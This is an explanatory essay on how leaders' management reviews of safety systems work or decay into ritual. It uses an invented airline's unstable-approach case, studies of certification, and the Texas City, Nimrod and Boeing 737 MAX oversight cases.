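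The safety manager then writes a two-page briefing paper for the review. ICAO recommends giving decision makers context along with the data, including known defects in the data and the advantages, limits and risks of a decision. The manager therefore starts with the figures for the mountain airport and confirms that the airline has not changed how it records unstable approaches, since such a change could have produced a false rise. The manager also includes the audit finding that crews follow the published procedure, and gives a likely cause of the rise. Since last spring, air traffic controllers have kept arriving aircraft higher for longer, which leaves crews less distance to slow down.

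The paper ends with three options:

- More training on the existing procedure would cost $60,000, but crews already fly it correctly.
- A redesigned procedure, with simulator training for the 80 pilots who fly to the airport, would cost $120,000 and take eight weeks.
- Suspending flights to the airport until the new procedure is ready would remove the risk at once and cost about $4 million a month.

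A paper like this is easier to act on than a summary score. In 2013 ICAO suggested that companies could award points for each alert avoided and each target met, then add them up. Its sample results for Alpha Airline would earn 7 points out of a possible 23. That is a low score, but it doesn't show which hazard to deal with. One of Alpha's indicators, engine shutdowns in flight, set off an alert but still met its yearly target, because the average improved despite some bad months.

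### The discussion and the decision

The review takes place on 14 April. The finance director asks whether bad winter weather could explain the rise and whether the airline could wait another quarter. The safety manager replies that winds at the airport were much the same last winter, when the rate was 9. The head of flight operations confirms the change in air traffic control and thinks crews could cope by slowing down earlier. The chief executive asks what would happen to passengers if the airline suspended the route, and whether it is safe enough to keep flying it for eight more weeks. The head of flight operations proposes using only crews with recent experience of the airport until then.

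The chief executive chooses the redesign. The minutes record the decision as follows:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 48 unstable approaches in 3,000 flights to the mountain airport, against 27 at last year's rate |
| Decision | Redesign the approach so that crews slow down earlier, and train all 80 pilots who fly it |
| Reason | Crews already follow the current procedure, which no longer suits the way controllers handle arrivals |
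| Risk accepted in the meantime | Flights continue with recently experienced crews only; the chief executive accepts the remaining risk until 9 June |
| Money | $120,000, taken from the cabin refurbishment budget |
| Owners and due dates | Head of flight operations: new procedure by 5 May. Head of training: simulator sessions by 9 June |
| Measure of success | No more than 10 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights at the airport from July to September |
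| Next checks | Progress on 14 July, results on 13 October |

Clause 9.3 does not require this much detail. ISMS.online's *How to Implement ISO 27001:2022 Clause 9.3.2 Management Review Inputs*, a vendor's guide, lists assigned owners among the clause's requirements, but the common template puts them in clause 6.2, on planning how to meet objectives. That clause requires a company to determine what it will do, what resources it will need, who will be responsible, when the work will be finished and how the results will be evaluated. A sensible company applies the same list to the decisions of its reviews. Advisera similarly recommends an owner, a target date, the necessary resources and an intended result for each change in the move to the new ISO 9001.

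Companies are most likely to leave out the entries on reasons and accepted risk. A new head of flight operations who didn't know the reason for a change might restore the old procedure two years later to save fuel. Without the entry on risk, it would look as if nobody had decided to keep flying for eight weeks. If an aircraft ran off the runway in May, investigators would want to know who had judged the risk acceptable and on what evidence.

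The airline also needs to keep the documents that support the minutes. ICAO's 2013 list of safety records included notes of safety meetings, indicator charts, risk assessments, hazard reports and audit reports, all of which had to be traceable. An auditor should be able to trace the March chart to the briefing paper, the decision and finally the training records of the 80 pilots.

### The check at the next review

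On 14 July, the review begins with actions from earlier meetings. The new procedure came into use on time. The head of training reports that 78 of the 80 pilots have completed their sessions and that the other two, who were ill, may not fly to the airport until they do. But the airline has made only 700 flights to the airport since the training ended, with 7 unstable approaches, a rate of exactly 10 per 1,000. One more would have taken the rate above 11, so the chief executive keeps the item open.

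By 13 October, a full quarter of data shows 29 unstable approaches in 3,000 flights, or 9.7 per 1,000. This meets the measure of success, but the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because a run of bad months that triggers an alert usually includes some bad luck. The safety manager therefore also checks recorded flight data and finds that crews are now slowing down earlier, as the redesign intended. The chief executive closes the item because there is evidence that the cause has changed as well as the result. If the rate had stayed near 16 per 1,000 even though crews were slowing down earlier, the problem would have gone back to risk management, and suspending flights would have deserved a second look.

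### The same meeting, with the item "noted"

Now suppose the same people meet on 14 April with the same paper. The item comes eleventh on the agenda, after a long discussion of the summer schedule. The safety manager shows the chart. The finance director mentions the winter weather, and nobody asks about last winter. The head of flight operations says the department is aware of the problem. The minutes read, "The committee noted the increase in unstable approaches and will continue to monitor the situation."

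Everyone required attended the review, the inputs were complete and there are minutes, but the meeting produced no decision, budget or owner, and nothing for the July review to check. The airline has also implicitly accepted the risk of flying the old procedure indefinitely.

Doing nothing can be a good decision. If the safety manager had found that a software update had changed how the airline counted unstable approaches, the chief executive would have been right to leave the procedure alone. The minutes would then record that reason, who accepted it, and what would reopen the question, such as a fourth month above 4.5 after the safety manager had corrected the count. If the minutes record only "Noted", a later reader can't tell whether the leaders judged the problem harmless or moved on without considering it.

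The alert may then disappear even though no one has fixed the approach. Suppose the rate stays high and the year's mean is 4.7. The annual summary shows that the airline missed its target of 3.8, which was 5% below the previous year's mean. In January, however, the airline recalculates its alert lines from the bad year. If the standard deviation is still 0.5, the first line moves up to 5.2, and months at 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 no longer cause an alert. The new target, again 5% below the previous year's mean, is about 4.5, which is worse than the rate before the problem began.

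## Does management review work, or does it become a ritual?

Workplaces with a certified safety management system tend to have fewer injuries than similar workplaces without one, and the system is probably part of the reason. It is much less clear whether the leaders' review contributes, because almost every study measures the system as a whole. The case against such reviews rests mainly on fieldwork, interviews and accident investigations, which describe how safety meetings and paperwork can continue for years without affecting decisions.

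### Injuries at certified workplaces

Some of the best evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, the occupational safety standard that ISO 45001 replaced. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data on individual American workplaces. It found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would have overstated the standard's effect on safety.

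To correct for this, the study matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek a certificate, and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. It estimates that certification reduced all injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. For example, if cases fell from 10 to 8.75 a year at the uncertified workplaces, a 20% reduction would mean that they fell from 10 to 7 at the certified ones.

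Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the data. If a plant hires a manager who cares about safety, that manager may both apply for the certificate and reduce injuries by other means, and a matched comparison would show the whole reduction as an effect of the certificate. Workplaces also record their own injuries, and certification could change how carefully they do so.

Other studies point in the same direction, but less strongly. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability at 211 listed American manufacturers all improved after certification, relative to what would have been expected without it. The gains were larger at companies with complex, tightly coupled operations, where a fault in one place quickly affects others. *Quality Management and Job Quality*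 (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined ISO 9001, the quality standard, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far more likely to stay in business. Their injury rates fell slightly but their total injury costs did not, which is about what one would expect from a standard not aimed at hazards.

Only one of three certified companies in Iran had a better safety record after certification than before. A comparison that also included three uncertified companies found no sign of fewer injuries in the certified years, but with only six companies it could easily have missed a 20% reduction.

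A bigger problem is that these studies mostly count ordinary injuries, such as falls, cuts and strains. A plant can have few of those and still be close to an explosion. The evidence is therefore weakest for rare and very severe harm, which is what airlines and frontier AI developers most need to prevent.

### Why nobody has isolated the review

OHSAS 18001 required top management at every certified workplace to review the system at planned intervals, but it also required training, audits, hazard assessments and other measures. Comparing certified workplaces with uncertified ones therefore measures the combined effect of these requirements, and the 20% difference could come entirely from the training.

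Research on transport has the same gap. In a 2012 systematic review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Matthew Thomas concluded that safety management systems appeared to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but that there were few good evaluations. It was unclear whether any one element mattered more than the others, although management commitment and good communication affected employees' attitudes to safety.

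Airlines are especially hard to study because they have so few accidents. The invented airline with the mountain airport makes 120,000 flights a year. At roughly one fatal accident per five million flights, it would average one about every forty years. If better reviews halved its risk, nobody could see the difference in its accident record within a chief executive's career, so researchers have to use substitute measures such as staff attitudes, incident reports or the progress of recommendations.

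Karanikas took the last of these approaches in *Exploiting data from safety investigations and processes to assess performance* (2016). He found that only a small share of investigators' recommendations reached the final reports, and he partly blamed other departments' weak commitment to carrying them out. In a later paper he cross-referenced data from safety audits, meetings and investigations to see how well these activities fitted together. This comes close to testing a management review because it can show whether leaders discuss what auditors find, though not whether anyone is safer as a result.

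To study the effect of the review itself, researchers would need to find companies that follow the same standard but review differently. They could, for instance, compare companies where leaders regularly move money or staff as a result of the review with companies where leaders only note the reports. The minutes would provide much of the data, but companies have little reason to share them.

### Auditing what is easy to audit

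The best-known account of how checking becomes ritual is *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics. Power argued that auditors often inspect an organisation's system for controlling an activity because the activity itself is too complex or too expensive to observe directly. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to inspect, and a clean audit then reassures people who know little about the work itself.

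Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The organisation may adopt a standard on paper and carry on as before (decoupling). Or the audit may dominate the work, so that staff neglect whatever leaves no record. The book relies on examples, mostly British, and does not measure how common either problem is.

Later researchers looked for decoupling inside certified organisations. For a 2007 paper, Olivier Boiral, a Canadian management scholar, studied nine organisations certified under ISO 14001, the environmental standard. He described much of their adherence as ceremonial, with much effort going into documents and little change in practice. In 2012 he compared certificates to university degrees, for which some candidates study and others cram just before the exam.

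Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared facilities certified to ISO 14001 and found that those that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had done so superficially, though both held the same certificate. This supports the critics, because it shows that a certificate can hide poor practice. It also gives defenders some support, because thorough implementation was associated with better results.

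### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, apply a similar idea to safety departments. They define safety work as activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as meetings, audits and risk assessments, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, organizations rely on evidence of safety work instead. By this reasoning, a board or a regulator may accept a full set of minutes as proof that a company is safe, although the minutes mainly show that meetings took place.

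*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) suggests how this happens. The safety professionals in the study concentrated on administrative tasks, demonstrating safety to others and social contact. They found it organisationally difficult to change physical conditions, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve.

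Audits supply much of the evidence for a management review. *Audit masquerade* (2024), one of two studies of audits by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, examined 327 corrective actions that followed from audits and found that most of them corrected paperwork. An episode of the podcast *The Safety of Work*, with Hutchinson as guest, describes the connection between the audits and physical safety as weak. Asked whether audits make work safer, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends."

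The other study, *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024), examines 44 reports on major accidents and collects the investigators' statements about what a better audit could have done. It identifies nine kinds of failure. Some auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. Others knew about a problem but failed to prompt action as it grew worse, or worked without a clear purpose and scope. In some cases auditors missed the danger while praising the company's performance, which is worse than no audit because it gives leaders a reason to stop worrying.

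These reports cover only organisations that had an accident. They leave out companies that had equally poor audits but better luck, and companies where an audit prevented a disaster. *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits* (Le Coze and Dupré) also lists a "retrospective fallacy" among the unsettled issues in research on technological disasters. Investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the one warning that mattered from hundreds that did not.

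### How a review decays

A review can gradually lose its effect without anyone intending it. The following sequence uses the invented airline and is reconstructed from several kinds of evidence, because each of the studies above covers only part of it.

Management review usually starts to become a ritual when people soften bad news. A captain tells the flight operations action group that the mountain approach is going to put an aircraft off the runway. The group's summary calls the approach "demanding". The safety manager, who needs the head of flight operations to cooperate on three other projects, writes "increased crew workload" on the slide for the chief executive. Each change is defensible, and each person has a working relationship to protect. The low share of recommendations that reached the final reports in Karanikas's study fits this pattern, though poor investigation procedures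 may also explain it. *Culture follows structure*, by England's health safety investigator HSSIB, argues that staff who keep quiet are adapting rationally to the system they work in.

The indicators then change, because managers who must explain every red figure prefer figures that stay green, and they often help choose the indicators. The airline might replace its unstable-approach indicator with the share of pilots who have completed approach training, which reaches 98% and stays there. Bonuses make this worse. In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, a podcast interview with Hutchinson, the former construction chief executive Kell says that when a company rewards projects for having no lost-time injuries, managers can spend three hours arguing over whether a cut finger counts.

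With little left to argue about, the agenda becomes the standard's list of inputs. Someone makes a slide for each input and updates last quarter's text. Supplier performance and a possible runway accident each get five minutes. The list was meant to keep leaders from forgetting something, but leaders who follow it can also avoid deciding what matters most.

Next, the minutes come to be written for the auditor. The person writing them knows that an auditor will look for every required input but probably won't ask whether the discussion was any good, so "The committee reviewed audit results" is enough. Hutchinson told Kell that auditors had spoken at length about sites preparing a kind of theatre for the day of the visit. The auditors said they sometimes had to accept evidence that was technically sufficient, although they knew it was not quite right. Once auditors approve the minutes and the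 management review notes the good audit, each can be taken as evidence that the other is working, and this can continue indefinitely.

Finally, the deadlines for old actions keep moving. The redesign of the approach was due in May, then in September, and then was listed as "ongoing". Nobody loses money or standing when the date moves, and the department that would have to do the work saves money and keeps its standing. Gyenes describes a case in which people had told management the findings of earlier studies, but nobody followed up before the accident. By this stage the airline's leaders have the information they need but are used to not acting on it.

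### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit when flammable liquid overflowed from a vent stack and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All of the dead were in or near trailers as close as 121 feet to the equipment.

BP's executives tracked injuries to individuals, such as those from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, the Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, told reporters, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The company paid much less attention to process safety, which is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. A refinery can go months without a slip or fall and still overfill a tower. BP's management also rewarded personal safety rather than process safety, according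 to the Board's summary of root causes, which is reproduced in *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019), an essay on the agency. The federal workplace safety agency made much the same mistake. It concentrated its inspections on facilities with high injury rates, Oil & Gas Journal reports, and had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite fatal accidents there over two decades.

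The Board also found that managers did not encourage people to report bad news. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a later analysis of the accident, notes that company audits and assessments had identified serious risks but led to no intervention. It is hard to blame softened language for the whole failure, because some of the warnings were blunt. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005, for example, said that the site was likely to kill someone within the next 12 to 18 months.

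It is less certain how much reached the top. In a speech reported by Claims Journal (2007), Merritt said that the audits and warnings about process safety either never reached BP's executives and directors or drew no response from them. Better reporting would help only in the first case. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's chief executive had ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across the company's refineries soon after it acquired Texas City in 1999. A management review is supposed to show the person who made such a decision what its consequences were.

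EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* recounts that BP's own investigation traced the problems only as far up as the refinery's managers, whereas the Board found deficiencies "at all levels" of the company. The Board's view seems more convincing, because the refinery's managers could improve procedures but did not set the corporation's budget or decide which safety figures executives in London would watch.

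### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes this as the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident in a theatre of operations since the Falklands War. Haddon-Cave was a senior barrister when he led the public inquiry, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

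The RAF already had a document, the Nimrod's safety case, that should have identified the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared it for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says the work took four years and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave concluded that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

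The 2004 handover meetings bear most directly on management review. The required parties attended, including QinetiQ as independent adviser, and they had a document to review. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard that later destroyed XV230. *The Nimrod Review* found that the company gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. It also found that QinetiQ's representatives had not read the reports and asked no intelligent questions, and that the ministry's team, which had left the project to a fairly junior person, signed off the work.

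The Nimrod safety case is an imperfect test of management review because it covered only one aircraft type. It still shows some of the same steps. People softened bad news before it reached the customer, and unresolved hazards passed through a formal meeting without consequences for anyone. It does not support the idea that managers pick indicators that will keep looking good, since the reassuring figure was the aircraft's 30 years in service.

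BP did not act on serious risks that people had found at Texas City, whereas in the Nimrod case the people who were meant to find the danger did not look hard enough. An executive who asked only "what have we done about last year's findings?" might have helped at Texas City but would have learned little about the Nimrod, because the most important danger was not among the findings.

### What defenders say

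HSSIB argues that aviation, nuclear power and rail achieved large reductions in harm by building safety management into their formal structure and making it a legal requirement. The argument has some merit, but better engines, navigation, training and accident investigation had made flying much safer long before ICAO adopted its standard on safety management systems for airlines in 2006. The formal systems may have extended that progress.

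A more specific defence of management review is that a scheduled date and a list of required topics can bring up neglected matters, even when nobody present wants to discuss them. Busy leaders tend to deal with whatever is urgent, and a slowly deteriorating safety control is rarely urgent until it fails. Taylor, Carhart and colleagues give this argument some support in *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*. They compared the investigations of twelve disasters in different industries, including the loss of a space shuttle and the collapse of a walkway, and found significant similarities in the organisational and cultural problems that came before them. If such problems recur, it makes sense to ask about them at every review.

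In the BP case Merritt describes, a standing agenda item on overdue process safety findings would have ensured that the information reached the executives. It would not have forced them to respond, but it would have left a record that they knew, which gives executives a personal reason to act.

Rae and Provan, though critics, also argue that safety work may be necessary even when it prevents no injuries, because it helps an organisation make sense of an uncertain world and persuades outsiders that it is doing enough to be allowed to operate. These benefits are a good reason for a company to hold reviews, but they give a regulator little reason to trust those reviews.

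The quality of leaders' involvement also varies, which both sides can cite as evidence. Blackmore (1995) reports on some 20 audits in which the offshore division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined how oil and gas companies managed safety at corporate level. The inspectors found both strong and weak examples. Blackmore opens with Lord Cullen's verdict on the senior managers of Occidental, whose Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. "They said and believed all the right things", Cullen wrote, but they did not monitor progress or make sure that the necessary actions were carried out. Sincere commitment was evidently not enough without following up precise actions, which a management review is designed to enforce.

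Taken together, the evidence favours keeping management reviews without assuming that they work. Aravind and Christmann's results suggest that the benefit depends on how thoroughly people apply a standard, and the injury studies would be hard to explain if certified systems usually existed only on paper. But injuries are easier to reduce than disasters, because they happen often enough for managers to see whether a change has worked. Disasters are rare, so a review that does nothing to prevent them can continue for longer before anyone notices.

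### Remedies

Most proposals try to give leaders evidence that their own managers have not filtered. MITRE's *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (2021) recommends combining audits, which check compliance with minimum criteria, with separate evaluations of whether the safety programme finds risks and reduces them to an acceptable level. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Key lessons from incidents related to audits* (2021), from a chemical engineering body, advises organisations to seek assurance about their operations rather than reassurance that all is well. A chief executive can act on that advice by asking an auditor what the audit could not test.

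Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, proposes that auditors watch the work, interview staff and talk to groups of workers to check whether people do the job as the written procedure describes. Any difference would lead to corrective action. Wassenaar also proposes replacing the single general audit with a series of audits on particular themes, and training directors to ask useful questions about the results.

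Wassenaar's article reports that New Zealanders were about twice as likely as Australians to die at work between 2016 and 2022, although New Zealand's 2015 law requires directors to verify their company's safety arrangements. This is weaker evidence against that duty than it looks, because New Zealand modelled its law on Australia's, which imposed much the same duty. The figures also include 2019, when a volcanic eruption in New Zealand killed 22 people on tourist trips. Wassenaar acknowledges that the link between the duty and safety outcomes needs more research.

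Better indicators are another remedy. After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard set of process safety indicators in 2010, on the Board's recommendation. The set counts serious leaks and smaller failures, such as demands on safety systems, which happen often enough to show a trend before a disaster. Outside review can also help, because outsiders can report problems that insiders have learned not to mention. The Board urgently called for an independent panel to examine BP's oversight and safety culture, and it also asked the company to appoint a director with expertise in refinery operations and process safety.

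According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's later digest of the Texas City case, the recipients have successfully closed 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations. That count measures completion, and actions can be completed even when review has become a ritual. BP's later record is a reason for caution. On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and the rig's owner were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people.

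After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, home-grown, proportionate and easy to understand. The new name was meant to get writers to look for ways the aircraft could fail, instead of assuming it was safe and collecting proof. The same change would suit a management review. A safety manager could open with the two or three ways the airline is most likely to have an accident this year, and put the on-target indicators in an appendix.

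The decisions themselves may also need attention. In *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, Lea (2025) found in a review of earlier research that recommendations tended to target individuals' behaviour rather than faults in the system, and that researchers disagreed about how to judge whether a recommendation was effective. Telling pilots to take more care on the mountain approach costs little and lets everyone close the item. Redesigning the approach costs more, but it would probably keep working even after pilots forgot the warning.

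Regulators have some influence over whether management review becomes a ritual, since companies prepare for whatever inspectors check. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) discussed what evidence inspectors have when they try to protect front-line workers indirectly, by regulating management systems. European aviation inspectors already get some evidence by talking to staff as well as reading the minutes.

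There is little evidence that any of these remedies prevents accidents, and most of them rest on expert judgement after something went wrong. A company with many sites could gather better evidence fairly cheaply by choosing half the sites at random and having their leaders begin every review with the oldest unfinished action. The leaders would either cancel the action with a written reason or fund it and assign it a new owner during the meeting. After two years, people from outside the sites could count the known hazards that remained at each one, without looking at the minutes.

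## How did Boeing's board oversee safety?

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. At the time, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. The board created one in 2019, filled it with independent directors and arranged for regular reports. In January 2024 a panel still blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, because Boeing's workers had not put back four bolts. Shareholders sued the directors after the crashes and again after the blowout, and obtained many of the board's papers, so outsiders know unusually well what managers told the board about safety.

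### Before and between the crashes

In both crashes, flight-control software that was new to the MAX relied on a single faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors and officers in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about how companies incorporated in the state are run. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled on whether the suit could go ahead. A judge at that stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so her opinion describes the shareholders' unproven allegations.

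The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety. Boeing replied that its Audit Committee oversaw risk, but Zurn thought the committee's papers showed that it focused mainly on financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. Managers were not required to report on it at set times, and what they chose to tell the directors was mostly favourable. Employees had no channel for taking safety concerns to the board. Because the shareholders had the board's minutes and papers, Zurn could infer from the lack of safety discussions in them that few had taken place.

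The complaint was equally critical of the board's conduct between the two crashes. The board held its first call about the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018 more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. According to the shareholders, the directors treated the crash as a publicity and litigation problem and accepted management's assurances that the MAX was safe. In February 2019, the month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March, they put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished.

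### The Caremark duty

Directors of Delaware corporations have a duty of oversight named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the later of the two Boeing cases, describes the main ways directors can breach it. They can completely fail to set up a system that reports risks to them, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a "red flag", a warning so clear that inaction implies a deliberate disregard of duty.

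Either way, the shareholders must show bad faith. Directors who try to oversee a risk and do it badly have not breached the Caremark duty, even if they were grossly negligent.

In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court showed that the duty still had some force. The suit concerned a listeria outbreak that killed three people who had eaten Blue Bell ice cream. Blue Bell's board had no committee or regular process for food safety, and the court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk so central to the business. Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing and the safety of its aircraft.

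The Boeing suit was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Shareholders must first ask the board to bring the claim, unless most of the directors could not judge the request impartially. According to *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, Zurn excused the shareholders from asking because a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on all but one of the claims. The shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no reporting system for airplane safety and that it had ignored a red flag, the Lion Air crash. Zurn therefore refused to dismiss the claims against the directors, but dismissed those against the officers.

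The case then settled. No trial took place, and no court has found that the directors breached their duty.

### The settlement and the Aerospace Safety Committee

The parties signed the settlement in November 2021, and the court approved it early the next year. It brought Boeing $237.5 million, which went to the company because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. Zurn lists the main governance terms:

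- an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, to oversee the safety of Boeing's aerospace products and services;
- a Product and Services Safety Organization that reports to the chief engineer and to the committee;
- substantial requirements for reporting to the board and the committee;
- at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety oversight;
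- different people as chief executive and chair of the board.

Some of what the settlement required was already in place. Boeing says it formed the safety committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash, and it announced the committee as permanent that September (Boeing, 2019). The first chair was Edmund Giambastiani Jr., a retired admiral (Flight Safety Foundation, *Boeing Names New Safety Panel*, 2019). The settlement made it harder for a later board to drop the committee once public attention had moved on.

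The committee receives four kinds of report. The examples come from the papers that Zurn reviewed in the 2026 case, all from before the door-plug accident.

| Report | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SMS Risk Register | Known safety and quality risks, with measurements and remedies | Allegations that workers had wrongly "stamped" manufacturing steps as complete (June 2022) |
| In-Service Safety | Recent incidents, Boeing's response and the root causes | A possible loose part after someone used the wrong tool (June 2023) |
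| SMS Implementation | Progress with the safety management system, including Speak Up, the scheme for reporting concerns | Fewer Speak Up reports than in 2022 (December 2023) |
| Special Attention | Other matters that need the committee's attention, including repairs to earlier defects ("rework") | A 2.4% increase in the rework measure since 2022 (June 2023) |

Directors are supposed to learn of a significant incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting and heard from the chief aerospace safety officer twice a year, while the Audit Committee received an annual report on compliance risks. Boeing had, at least formally, addressed every oversight gap that shareholders had alleged in the first suit.

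### What an expert panel found inside the company

In 2020, Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety management. A panel of experts began work in March 2023. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, conducted over 250 interviews, ran surveys and visited six sites. Its findings appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Under an ODA, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. The panel was not asked to investigate particular accidents, and most of its evidence predates the door-plug accident.

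The panel found that Boeing's written SMS procedures followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Many employees knew little about the new SMS or its purpose, and many doubted that it would last. People at all levels were unaware of the measurements Boeing used to track safety. The training figures showed how many employees had completed a course but not whether they had learned anything.

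The findings about reporting are probably the most serious for a board committee. Employees doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about safety problems. Their managers did not consistently enter those concerns in the SMS, and the panel could not verify that anyone resolved them systematically. Managers who set employees' pay might also have to investigate reports from their own chain of command. The committee's papers could therefore summarize the SMS accurately and still omit much of what mechanics and engineers knew.

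Boeing also ran the SMS alongside its older safety processes, including its management-level safety review boards, to avoid disrupting them. The FAA panel could not tell which measurements belonged to which system. It found detailed procedures for judging the safety of product decisions, but none for identifying which business decisions affected safety. A decision to build more aircraft each month, for example, could affect safety.

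The panel also looked at executives' pay. The Aerospace Safety Committee advised on which safety measures to use in setting pay, but product safety accounted for about 4% of the company's annual bonus award for 2022. A share that small is unlikely to change how an executive treats a production target.

The panel credited Boeing with some changes. The company had moved the employees who act for the FAA out of the business units, which reduced opportunities to pressure them, and it had trained volunteers to explain the SMS to their colleagues. But when the panel asked for measurements showing that the reforms to this FAA-delegated work had succeeded, Boeing supplied none. The panel acknowledged that it relied mostly on interviews and documents, so it could not say how common each problem was.

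### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 at about 14,830 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the cause to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The fuselage had arrived from its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets beside the plug. To reach them, Boeing's workers had to remove the four bolts holding the plug in place and open it. Nobody on duty had experience opening or closing a plug. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), Boeing's rules required a removal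 record, which would have shown what to put back and triggered a quality inspection, but nobody created one. Workers closed the plug without the bolts, nobody inspected it, and Boeing delivered the aircraft to the airline.

The NTSB treated this lapse as part of a recurring problem. Boeing's instruction for removing parts was hard to use, and documented compliance problems went back at least ten years. The FAA had accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but they did not solve the problem. The FAA's audit and record systems were too poor to show that the same faults kept returning.

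Boeing's SMS, which was voluntary at the time, was still being developed and did not identify the risk in advance. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* calls the SMS inadequate in the two years before the accident and notes that it lacked formal FAA oversight. The Aerospace Safety Committee met regularly throughout those two years.

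### What reached the directors

Shareholders sued again after the accident, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. The complaint included 95 pages about reports to the board and its committees, and the shareholders called nearly all of these reports red flags. Zurn saw "yellow flags" about general risks, and the reports often explained what managers were doing about them. If courts treated detailed reports as evidence of disloyalty, boards would have a reason to ask for fewer of them.

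The ruling is weak evidence of how well the board oversaw safety. In 2021 the shareholders could allege that Boeing had no system for reporting on safety, but by 2026 it had one, and they had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith. Directors can act in good faith and still oversee safety too poorly to prevent an accident.

The directors knew some of the relevant facts, including that Boeing had lost experienced workers during the pandemic and that Spirit was delivering defective fuselages. In October 2023 the board authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit to help with its finances and operations. Managers also postponed some production targets when staffing or supplies fell short.

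The directors also knew about the false stamping. In 2022, managers reported root-cause analysis, new training and simpler instructions. In 2023, they reported that noncompliance had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. Zurn regarded this as a risk that managers were working on. In a management review, however, three years without improvement should lead to a different plan or a recorded decision to accept the risk for longer.

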